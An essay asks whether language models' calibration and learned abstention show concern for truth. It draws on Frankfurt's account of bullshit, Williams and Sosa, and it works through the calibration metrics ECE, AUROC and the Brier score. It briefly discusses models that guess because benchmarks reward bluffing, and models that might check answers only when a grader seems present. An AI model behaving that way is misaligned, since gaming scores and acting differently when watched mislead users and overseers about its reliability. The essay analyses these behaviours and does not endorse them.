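# Calibration and learned abstention as evidence that language models care about being right

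## The charge of indifference to truth and the argument against it

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text in response to text. Their answers to factual questions are often right, but some are made up, and these read much like the rest. Several philosophers conclude that the models are indifferent to truth. The argument against that conclusion draws on experiments in which a model's confidence follows the accuracy of its answers, or in which a model learns to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

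In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three separate attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each time, the model could have replied "I don't know", as the prompt implied it should if it didn't know the date.

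A language model may contain nothing that bears on whether a date it gives is right. Or it may contain clues that its training never taught it to use. For example, if it gives three different dates in three attempts, the variation suggests that it lacks the answer. The dispute is partly about which of these descriptions is closer to the facts, and partly about whether a model that ignores such a clue is any less indifferent to truth than one that never had it.

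### What Frankfurt meant by bullshit

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, which distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead his listener away from it, so he still takes the truth into account. A bullshitter does not base his statement on a belief that it is true or on a belief that it is false. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. A language model is truth-indifferent in this sense if it produces claims without regard to whether they are true.

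Frankfurt's best-known illustration is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that the reaction, taken at face value, is absurdly intolerant. He is interested in the complaint behind it, which is that Pascal offered a description without trying to get it right, rather than that she made a mistake, even a careless one.

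On Frankfurt's account, bullshit can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still defective because of how it was made. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly could therefore be bullshitting on all 100, so accuracy alone does not refute the charge that it is indifferent to truth.

A bullshitter may also know the truth, though Frankfurt implies this more than he states it. He writes that bullshit, unlike lying, does not require a person to think he knows how things are, and that the bullshitter pays attention to the facts only where they bear on getting away with what he says. Such a person may know the facts very well. So showing that a language model contains accurate information, even about its own reliability, would not clear it of the charge of indifference to truth. The information would also have to affect its answers,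 and for the right sort of reason.

Frankfurt argues that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. This fairly describes the situation of a chatbot that has to answer everyone. Frankfurt also considers a person who no longer believes that anyone can tell true statements from false ones. That person can either stop making assertions about the facts or keep making assertions that can only be bullshit. Abstention, the technical name for a model's declining to answer, corresponds to stopping. But the person who stops has given up on telling the truth as well as on deceiving, so a model that has learned to output "I don't know" may be avoiding bullshit without caring about the truth.

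### The charge against ChatGPT, and Fisher's reply

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater brought Frankfurt's charge against ChatGPT in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They count as bullshit any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise.

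"ChatGPT is bullshit" treats it as easy to show that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, meaning text produced with indifference to the truth. If the program has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it has intentions, they must come from its design, which aims at likely, human-sounding text. True sentences are often likely ones, which makes the program more accurate than chance, but a human bullshitter can be too. The paper is more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if such a function amounts to an intention, then the program intends to pass for something it is not. The paper accepts that this step depends on disputed views about the mind.

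The two halves of the argument for soft bullshit call for different replies. If a program without a mind is indifferent by definition, no experiment on its confidence could count against the charge. If the charge rests on what the design aims at, then it matters what developers train a model to do, and predicting likely text is only part of that. *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, a blog post by the philosopher Landes (2025), makes both kinds of claim. It says "There's nothing there to do the caring", which is a claim about what a model is, and it also says that models present false things as confidently as true ones, which can be measured.

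Fisher (2024), replying in the same journal with *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks that the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but that the argument moves too quickly. She points out that if a model has no intentions, it is doubtful that it says anything at all, just as wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without anyone calling for quiet. If the model says nothing, it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to mental states, as answering a fact-seeking prompt with a claim that the model has not first assessed for truth or falsity. Unconstrained next-word generation fits that definition, and Fisher takes it to be how models work by default.

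Whether a language model bullshits depends on how it is built. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of any such incident. Fisher does not claim to know what had changed, and one prompt tried twice is thin evidence of anything stable. She uses the two responses to illustrate that a model can have guardrails that check a claim before it reaches the user, for example against online sources or by passing a calculation to other software. A model that checks its claims this way is not bullshitting, even if its sources are poor and the claim is false, just as a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood from a poor source is not bullshitting.

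Fisher's guardrails mostly rely on documents and other programs outside the model. The argument from calibration and abstention concerns a possible check inside the model, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Whether models have such an estimate, and what it does, depends on how developers build them.

### How developers make a model

Developers start with a very large body of text, which they split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. Landes gives the example of "I knocked my pencil off of my", after which a model might put 50% on "desk", 10% on "table" and 5% on "notebook". To write, the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text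 and repeats the process. A model with only this training is called a base model.

Nobody rewards a base model for truth as such. It picks up truths because people write them down: as Fisher notes, sentences that name Paris as the capital of France are far more common than sentences that name Berlin. Birthdays are harder, since no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues prove a result about such cases. They turn any language model into a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Under conditions that a well-fitted base model should roughly meet, and where plausible errors far outnumber valid statements,

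error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when judging.

The judge does badly when the facts have no pattern, so the generator must err. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Even a model fitted as carefully as possible to perfectly accurate text would produce false dates, so invented answers are weaker evidence that a model is indifferent to truth.

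The next stage is preference training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. People generally prefer true answers when they can tell, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in the output. But raters who cannot check a claim can only judge how good it looks. The description of ChatGPT as aimed at convincing people fits this stage better than it fits text prediction.

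Developers also train many recent models with verifiable rewards. They set problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests, and reward the model when the check succeeds. For these problems the reward depends on being right, so "designed only to produce likely text" no longer describes the design accurately.

Even so, rewarding right answers can discourage honesty about doubt. Suppose a model's guess has a probability p of being correct. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guessed at random, where p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models are scored this way. In their example,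 a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses when unsure. They compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. The student may know that he is bluffing, so three wrong dates don't settle whether DeepSeek-V3 had any internal sign that it was guessing.

### Three places to look for confidence

Researchers look for such signs in three places, and each yields a confidence signal, which is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

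Researchers can read a model's confidence in an answer from its token probabilities. If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the two together have a probability of 0.72. Calculating this takes little computation if the developer exposes the token probabilities. However, the result combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model may be sure of a date but split the probability between "3 July" and "July 3rd".

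Researchers can also ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure the size of the largest group. The three birthdays all differed, so they get the lowest possible score for three answers. But answers can also agree and be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", ten independent trials all produced either 2 or 3, so at least five gave the same wrong answer. The word has one D.

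The remaining signal is the confidence the model states in words, either as a hedge such as "I think" or as a figure such as "70% sure". This is the signal ordinary users see. The model learned to produce these statements through the same training as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that they match the token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers. Evidence that one of these signals is well calibrated therefore doesn't show that the others are.

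### The argument in three premises

The case against truth-indifference can now be set out in full.

1. Models' confidence follows correctness: it tends to be higher for their right answers than for their wrong ones.
2. That confidence governs what they say, so that a model with low confidence hedges, declines or asks where it would otherwise have asserted.
3. It does so in a way that amounts to concern for being right.

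If all three hold of a model, that model is not indifferent to truth.

The first premise is empirical and proves little by itself, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may know exactly how shaky his claims are. The argument depends more on the second premise, and there are early reasons to doubt it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from five models carried no hedge, although the models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% against 11.1%). The study had no access to token probabilities, so it could not determine whether the models lacked an internal signal or had one that their wording did not reflect.

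Someone who accepts Fisher's definition might stop here, since an estimate that tracks correctness and determines whether the model makes a claim is arguably an assessment of that claim, and a model that assesses its claims is not bullshitting mindlessly. But caring about being right requires more than assessment. A supermarket scanner uses a check digit to test whether it has read a barcode correctly and rejects the item if the test fails, yet nobody thinks the scanner cares. The third premise therefore needs further conditions. Plausibly, the model's estimate would have to keep influencing what it claims even when reward or approval favours a different answer, and would have to lead to some effort to find out what is true. Anyone who holds that a program without a mind cannot care about anything will still find this insufficient, and no behavioural experiment will change that verdict.

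The main empirical counter-argument is that models often lose some of their calibration after preference training. When a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. According to the objection, if confidence stops matching correctness once models are trained for approval, then the earlier match was a by-product of predicting text and not a sign that the models cared about being right.

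## What it would be to care about being right

People acquire their concern for truth from things like exams, professional training and the embarrassment of public mistakes. The origin of a disposition doesn't settle whether it is a form of concern, so calibration could be one even if it is a by-product of predicting text. As a working definition, a person cares about being right on a question if she lets her evidence about the truth decide what she says, makes an effort to get that evidence, and keeps doing both when another answer would benefit her more.

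### Reliability, knowledge, honesty and caution

Caring in this sense differs from being reliable, though the two are easy to confuse. A printed tide table is nearly always accurate but can't care about anything, and a first-year medical student may care intensely and still be wrong half the time. The philosopher Colin McGinn, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2003, gives examples of people who care about the truth and are wrong, or who are right without such care. Someone who weighs all the evidence, as concern for truth requires, may mistakenly conclude that the man holding a smoking gun over a corpse is the killer. Someone else may disregard the evidence, persuade himself by wishful thinking that he will win the lottery, and then win it.

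A person can also have knowledge without concern for the truth, as Frankfurt's bullshitter can. McGinn imagines a cigarette executive who knows the evidence that his product is harmful but is unwilling to say so. Whether knowledge implies concern depends on how we define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. Four don't mention motive. They require, for example, that the model's confident answer be true and fit with its other answers, or that there be some justification for it. The fifth, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue. Applied to a model, it requires that the cause of the belief be "motivated only by truthfulness".

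Honesty is closer to concern for truth, but it is only part of it. In another version of the example, the executive sincerely believes that cigarettes are harmless because he has ignored the best evidence. He is honest when he says so, but he has not taken care to be right. A spy who lies to everyone she meets, on the other hand, may take great care to get the facts right in her reports.

Caution is the easiest of the four to mistake for concern, because both can lead someone to decline to answer. The philosopher William James held that we have two competing goals in forming beliefs, to have true ones and to avoid false ones. Carter uses this idea in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* to explain what is wrong with guessing, and it also explains what is wrong with never answering. A person who believed nothing would make no errors, but she would have given up on having true beliefs,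 which anyone who cares about the truth also wants. "I don't know" is therefore evidence of concern only if the person would have answered had she known.

### Williams on accuracy and sincerity

The fullest account of these distinctions is in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Pocius (2020) points out in *Truthfulness*, a dissertation on the book, that people often use "truthful" to mean only "honest". But for Williams, truthfulness includes wanting to know the truth and finding it out, as well as telling it to others.

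Williams divides truthfulness into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy is the disposition to take care over one's beliefs by looking for the best evidence within reason, weighing it impartially and staying open to counter-evidence. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one actually believes. McGinn explains that Williams counts both as virtues, and not merely as dispositions, because they have to overcome obstacles such as laziness, wishful thinking and the advantages of lying. If nothing ever pulled a person away from the truth, we would learn little about her from the fact that she stuck to it.

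McGinn adds that a sincere person's honesty is not calculated to benefit her. Suppose an acquaintance asks whether you have seen the $100 bill he left behind, and you have just spotted it under a plate. You could lie and keep it. If you say "Yes, it's right here" without weighing what you would lose, you show a sincerity that you could not have shown by telling him the time, when lying would gain you nothing.

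Williams also tries to explain why truthfulness is valuable. He imagines a small early society whose members each see different things and benefit from sharing what they know. One person can warn the others of a bear only if she has looked carefully and reports what she saw. Both virtues are useful to such a society, but Williams thinks truthfulness is also valuable in itself. McGinn objects that the story shows only what truthfulness is good for. A review of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same objection, and adds that deception can be useful too, as when a doctor lies to a dying child. Anyone who values truthfulness only for its benefits has a reason to abandon it whenever a lie would bring more of them.

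McGinn also objects that our duty is to respect the evidence, because evidence is our only route to the truth. Williams replies that evidence just is what supports the claim that something is true, so respecting it already involves the idea of truth. On either view, one can test for concern for truth by looking at how someone handles evidence, and a false answer does not by itself count against that concern.

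### Truth for its own sake and truth as a guide

A person's concern for truth is instrumental if she wants the truth for the sake of something else, such as money or a safe journey, and final if she wants the truth for itself. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argues in "Rational Credence and the Value of Truth" (2008) that final concern is not what keeps a person's confidence in line with her evidence.

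Suppose that a woman thinks a statement 70% likely to be true, and could choose to be more confident or less. Suppose also that she wants only to be close to the truth, and measures closeness by how much confidence she places in whichever answer is correct. If she stays at 0.7, the expected value is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she makes herself certain, it is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

By her own measure of closeness to the truth, she should become certain, even though her evidence does not support certainty. By other measures, she should keep her current level of confidence, but wanting to be close to the truth does not determine which measure she should use.

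The result changes when she has to act on her confidence. Imagine that someone will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true, at a price that is equally likely to be anything between nothing and £1. She buys whenever the price is below her confidence, x. If the statement has a probability c of being true, her expected profit in pounds is

∫₀ˣ (c − t) dt = cx − x²/2,

which is largest when x = c. With c at 0.7, she can expect to make 24.5p if her confidence is 0.7 and only 20p if she is certain, because certainty leads her to overpay. Gibbard's conclusion, which he reaches in more general terms, is that the value of confidence as a guide to action accounts for a feature of rational confidence that a pure love of truth does not.

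This means that good calibration is no sign that a language model cares about being right for its own sake. A system that needed its confidence for some other purpose would have at least as much reason to keep it accurate. The argument also gives some support to those who think models do care about being right. If caring about accuracy as a means to something else is enough to keep a person's confidence rational, it is less obvious that a model needs more than that to count as caring about being right.

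### Sosa on guessing and judging

Ernest Sosa, an American philosopher, distinguishes guessing from judging, and he compares thinking to archery. A skilfully shot arrow may hit the target only because one gust blew it off course and another blew it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if it hits because of the archer's skill. Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* describes how this applies to answering questions. A quiz contestant who guesses and an oncologist making a diagnosis are both trying to answer correctly, but the oncologist is trying to do so through her own competence, so only she is making a judgment in Sosa's sense.

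A competent answer can still be a guess. Sosa describes an eye test in which he keeps reading after the letters become too small for him to be confident whether one is an E or an F. Unknown to him, he gets that line right every year. As Carter explains, Sosa thinks that this reader is still guessing, and would be even if something like therapy made him more confident. To do more than guess, he would need confirmation that he is reliable at that size. There is evidence that his answers are good, but he cannot use it when deciding whether to answer.

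The archer also has to decide which shots to take. Sosa's huntress Diana needs one skill to hit her target and another to pick a target she is likely to hit. Someone answering questions can likewise be good or bad at choosing when to attempt an answer. Sosa (2019), in *Suspension as Spandrel*, extended the theory to suspending judgment. In the later version, as Greco sets it out, judging and suspending share the aim of judging if and only if one would succeed. Saying "I don't know" can therefore be part of pursuing a right answer, as holding fire is part of hunting. A wild guess need not show indifference to being right either. Carter describes a starving traveller at a fork in the road who has been told that only one branch leads to food. The traveller has to choose, and may care very much about choosing correctly.

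Other philosophers think that Sosa asks too much. According to *A Simpler Model of Judgment*, judging requires only an intention to answer correctly, because intending to answer aptly would require the concept of aptness, which few people outside philosophy have. On this view, a detective who names the murderer too early has chosen badly, as Sosa says, but that choice is separate from the aim of the judgment itself. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* gives Sosa some support. It notes that when evidence only slightly favours a claim, we are willing to guess that it is true but not to judge that it is, which is hard to explain if both acts aim simply at being right. The simpler model still sets the more reasonable test here, because it does not require a language model to have a concept that most people lack.

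Sosa says less about looking for evidence. Greco reports that Sosa treats the choice of which questions to pursue, and when to stop, as a matter of intellectual ethics, outside the theory of knowledge. In *The Boundaries of Gnoseology*, Navarro and Pino (2024) accept that knowledge should be assessed by its aim, but they object to where Sosa draws this line, guided by his image of the archer. The image suggests that the theory of knowledge covers only a single performer at the moment of the shot. Williams draws no such line, because he counts taking trouble to find out as part of Accuracy.

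### Four marks of concern

Together, these accounts suggest four marks of concern for truth. No single author gives this list, which arranges requirements that they state separately.

- Tracking: the subject has an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the estimate follows correctness.
- Use: the estimate governs what the subject says, so that it asserts, hedges or declines accordingly.
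- Persistence: the estimate still governs what the subject says when reward or approval pulls the other way.
- Inquiry: the subject takes steps to find out what it does not know, where it can.

The eye-test reader lacks tracking, because his answers are good but his estimate of how good they are is poor. Use corresponds to Diana's choice of shots and, when the answer is a claim made to someone else, to Williams's Sincerity. Persistence comes from Williams's point that virtues have temptations to overcome, and inquiry comes from the active side of Accuracy. Each mark is a matter of degree. For example, a person may resist a small bribe but take a large one, and even a careful scholar stops checking at some point.

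Five cases show how the marks work:

| Case | Tracking | Use | Persistence | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer that blanks its display when out of range | Crudely | Yes | Nothing to resist | No |
| A quiz contestant who passes because wrong answers cost points | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A forecaster paid by accuracy who has no interest in weather | Yes | Yes | While the pay lasts | Yes |
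| An official who hedges everything to avoid blame | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| A scholar who checks a footnote nobody will read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermometer has a rudimentary form of abstention, since its display goes blank when a reading would probably be wrong. But it doesn't respond to rewards, so the fact that it stays blank is not persistence. And if someone points a hairdryer at it, it will indicate that the room is hot and do nothing to find out why the reading rose.

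Suppose a quiz contestant has a good sense of what he knows. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, he answers when he thinks his chance of being right is better than even. If wrong answers stop losing points, he answers everything. This does not make him a bullshitter, since everyone watching knows that quiz answers may be guesses. But his passes are evidence about the scoring, not about whether he cares about being right. The same is true when a language model declines to answer only because its training penalised errors.

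The official sounds careful, but he would use the same words about a matter he was sure of. He may well have an accurate private estimate, but it doesn't affect what he says. He may even prefer not to find out, because knowing would make him responsible. His case is a reason not to treat hedges as evidence of caring about being right. A model that attached "I may be wrong" to every answer would resemble him.

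The forecaster is the hardest of the five to classify. To earn her money she has to keep her confidence accurate, report it faithfully and look for better data. She will also resist some kinds of pressure. If the organisers of an outdoor concert ask for a sunny forecast, she refuses, because a wrong forecast would lose her money. But if her employer starts to pay by audience approval, she gives the forecasts the audience likes. She does care about the truth, but only as a means to being paid. Anyone testing for persistence therefore has to specify which rewards the test changes. A model trained to be accurate could likewise resist a user's displeasure and still stop aiming for accuracy if the rewards in its training changed.

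Even the scholar's behaviour does not establish her motives. Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, quotes Williams's fear that the humanities may slide from seriousness into "a finally disenchanted careerism". A careerist might check the same footnote out of habit, or from a vague fear that someone will one day notice a mistake. To tell the scholar from the careerist, we would have to see how each behaves in other cases. Someone who is only following habit may take as much trouble over the punctuation of a reference as over whether the book supports the claim.

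### Whether the marks are enough

The cases of the forecaster and the scholar divide opinion about what else concern for truth requires. On the dispositional view, having the four marks across a wide range of questions and pressures is enough for a subject to care about being right. On the motivational view, the subject must also aim at the truth for its own sake, and perhaps be the kind of subject that has desires.

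The best argument for the dispositional view begins with how we judge one another. We cannot inspect a colleague's motives directly, so we watch what she does when she is tired or when a convenient result turns out to be doubtful. Suppose two people would behave identically in every possible situation, under any scheme of rewards, in public and alone. It is hard to say what it would mean for only one of them to care about the truth. A defender of this view can also explain why the forecaster seems not to care about truth itself. We know what she would do if her pay changed, and that is a fact about her dispositions, so we don't need a separate inner ingredient to account for our verdict.

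A defender of the motivational view can reply that it takes very little to have an aim. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* remarks that a digestive system can aim to break down food without having any concepts, because its aim is not an intention. The system also adjusts to what arrives and keeps working whatever its owner would prefer, yet nobody thinks that it cares about food. If such aims do not amount to caring about food, a more elaborate set of them may not amount to caring about truth. Caring about something seems to involve its mattering to the one who cares. The explanation of the behaviour is also relevant, because a person who tells the truth because it is the truth and one who tells it because it benefits them are doing different things, even when they say the same words.

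Defenders of the dispositional view can answer part of this. The four marks require flexible behaviour on questions that nobody foresaw, whereas a digestive system deals with one kind of problem in a few fixed ways. The point about explanation is harder to answer. It shows that concern for truth cannot derive wholly from some other aim, but defenders of the motivational view sometimes also conclude that only a being with feelings or desires could have such a concern, which needs a separate argument about minds.

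Different findings would bear on the two views. On the dispositional view, experiments can test whether a model cares about truth. The case that models care would be weaker if their confidence stopped governing their answers whenever the scoring favoured guessing or a user favoured a falsehood. Evidence that the marks of caring held up under pressures unlike any in training would strengthen it. Success on familiar tests would count for less, since a model may have learned what those tests reward.

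For the motivational view, evidence of that kind is relevant but incomplete, because researchers would also need to know what the behaviour is for. If a model checked its answers only when something inside it registered that a grader was present, the checking would look like a means to a grade. If the same internal process drove checking on all subjects, with or without any sign of a grader, that would be evidence of a concern for truth that does not depend on reward. Developers' use of rewards in training would not settle the question, just as the usefulness of truthfulness in Williams's early society does not show that its members valued truthfulness only for its uses.

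Fierro and colleagues say that how to test a model for intellectual virtue is an open question. They suggest tracing a prediction to the training text behind it, or examining the model's internal workings to tell recalled facts from guesses. Either method could show where an answer came from, which is useful for tracking, but showing that the model was aiming at the truth would take further work. On the strictest motivational view, which requires desires, we would also need evidence that the model wants anything at all.

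The two views reach different verdicts only about a system that has all four marks. If a model's answers follow approval rather than its own estimate of the truth, both views imply that it does not care about being right, at least on those questions.

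## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Tracking, the first of the four marks, requires an estimate that follows correctness, and researchers most often look for it by measuring calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Checking this requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. The score can come from any of the three confidence signals, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask anyone who reports calibration to name the signal used, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

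Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a model can be calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. This limits what calibration can show about whether the model cares about being right.

### Three models that are right equally often

Imagine three models that answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right.

- Model A says that it is 60% sure of every answer.
- Model B says 90% on 50 of the questions, where it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, where it gets 15 right.
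- Model C gives the same answers as B, but says 99% where B says 90%, and 70% where B says 30%.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups, called bins, by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger bins:

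ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Model A has a single bin, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is 0. B's error is also 0, because it is right 90% of the time when it says 90% and 30% of the time when it says 30%. For C, the error is

0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.70| = 0.245.

By this measure A and B are equally good and C is much worse. Yet A's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that predicting the overall accuracy every time, as A does, can push ECE towards zero.

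The choice of bins also affects ECE. Suppose B swapped its labels and said 30% where it is usually right and 90% where it is usually wrong. Its ECE would be 0.6 with two bins but 0 with one, because its average confidence and its accuracy would both still be 60%.

A lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

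Every pair of A's answers is a tie, so A scores 0.5. B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. B's AUROC is therefore

(1,575 + 750/2) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81.

C has the same AUROC as B because AUROC depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the answers, and that order is the same for both.

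The difference matters when a model is allowed to abstain. If B declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 50%, its wrong answers fall from 40 to 5, but it also loses 15 right ones. C could do equally well with a cutoff of 80%, while any cutoff would make A answer either every question or none.

### A score that combines the two

Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950, for weather forecasts, that reflects both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

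Brier = (1/N) Σ (confidence_i − outcome_i)².

Lower is better. For A the score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. B scores 0.15 and C about 0.23.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the actual probability. If an answer has a probability c of being right and the model reports x, the expected penalty is

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c),

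which is smallest when x = c. Developers can also use such rules as rewards in training.

Foster and Hart (2026) note in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty gives rise to a proper scoring rule. The earlier example of the £1 ticket gives rise to the Brier score. If someone can buy such a ticket on each of a model's answers and takes the model's confidence as her own, her average profit in pounds is 0.30 minus half the Brier score. She makes an average of 18p a question with A, 22.5p with B and 18.3p with C.

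The Brier score splits into two parts, as statisticians have known since the 1960s. In Foster and Hart's terms, it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b).

The calibration part resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values. Refinement is the score that would remain if someone corrected every label to the accuracy of its bin. It depends only on how the model has grouped its answers.

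Refinement can also be written in terms of what the grouping contributes. All three models have an overall accuracy of 0.6, so if they could not separate their answers at all, their refinement score would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The grouping reduces this figure by an amount called resolution, which is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. B's bins are each 0.3 away from 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. For these models, the Brier score is therefore 0.24 plus the calibration part minus resolution.

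| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% or 70% | 0.245 | 0.81 | 0.084 | 0.09 | 0.234 |

A and C have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons, but C's fault is much easier to correct. Anyone who has seen C's record can read its 99% as 90% and its 70% as 30%, which turns it into B. Foster and Hart describe how to do this as the forecasts come in. Whenever the first forecaster says 70%, a second forecaster announces how often the event happened the previous times the first said 70%. In the long run, the second forecaster's Brier score is no worse than the first's refinement score.

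The second forecaster needs to know how to keep records but doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Relabelling would not help A, because its answers all carry the same label. This is why Foster and Hart see a forecaster's expertise in the refinement score. It is also a reason to give calibration less weight than discrimination when judging whether a model can tell what it knows.

### Calibrated forecasters who know nothing

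The statistician Dawid observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, though his forecasts are not good. He need not know the frequency in advance. Dawid considers a forecaster who, after r rainy days out of n, puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 3 rainy days in 10, his forecast is 4/12, or 33%. As long as the share of rainy days settles down to some value, his forecasts settle down to it too, so he ends up calibrated using only his record of past rain.

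A stricter test compares the forecaster's predictions with outcomes only on days that follow a rainy day. If rain comes in spells, it will rain on more of those days than he predicts.

Dawid's main theorem is that a coherent forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them on each day's events. He must be certain of his calibration both overall and on any infinite selection of days that an examiner picks using only information available beforehand. By his own probabilities, the expected difference between forecast and outcome is zero every day, so he expects the differences to average out.

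A coherent forecaster can be certain that he is calibrated and still be wrong. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the article, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, so the theorem implies that he is certain of his own calibration, yet his forecasts will probably fail within a few days. Dawid himself found it troubling that coherence requires a forecaster to rule out being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence against him.

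The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew a harsher conclusion in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He argued that if all coherent forecasters are sure of their own long-run calibration, then calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. He also argued that judging forecasters by short-run calibration tempts them to hide what they know.

Selecting models for low calibration error on 100-question tests can favour a model that gives every answer the same confidence over one whose confidence separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Suppose that Model B's answers really do have chances of 90% and 30% of being right, and that we test it on many fresh sets of 100 questions. Luck will move the counts of right answers away from 45 and 15, so B's ECE will average about 0.04. If B gave 60% confidence every time, its ECE would average only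 about 0.03, because luck evens out more in one large group than in two small ones.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Forecasters who rely on the frequency of rain need that frequency to stabilize. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without this assumption. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather.

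If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and prevent him from being calibrated. It makes rain fall whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can instead pick his forecast at random, so that Nature must choose the weather without knowing what he will say. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an example in which he says 30% or 60%, each with probability one half. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises in a suitable way can become calibrated on any sequence of weather.

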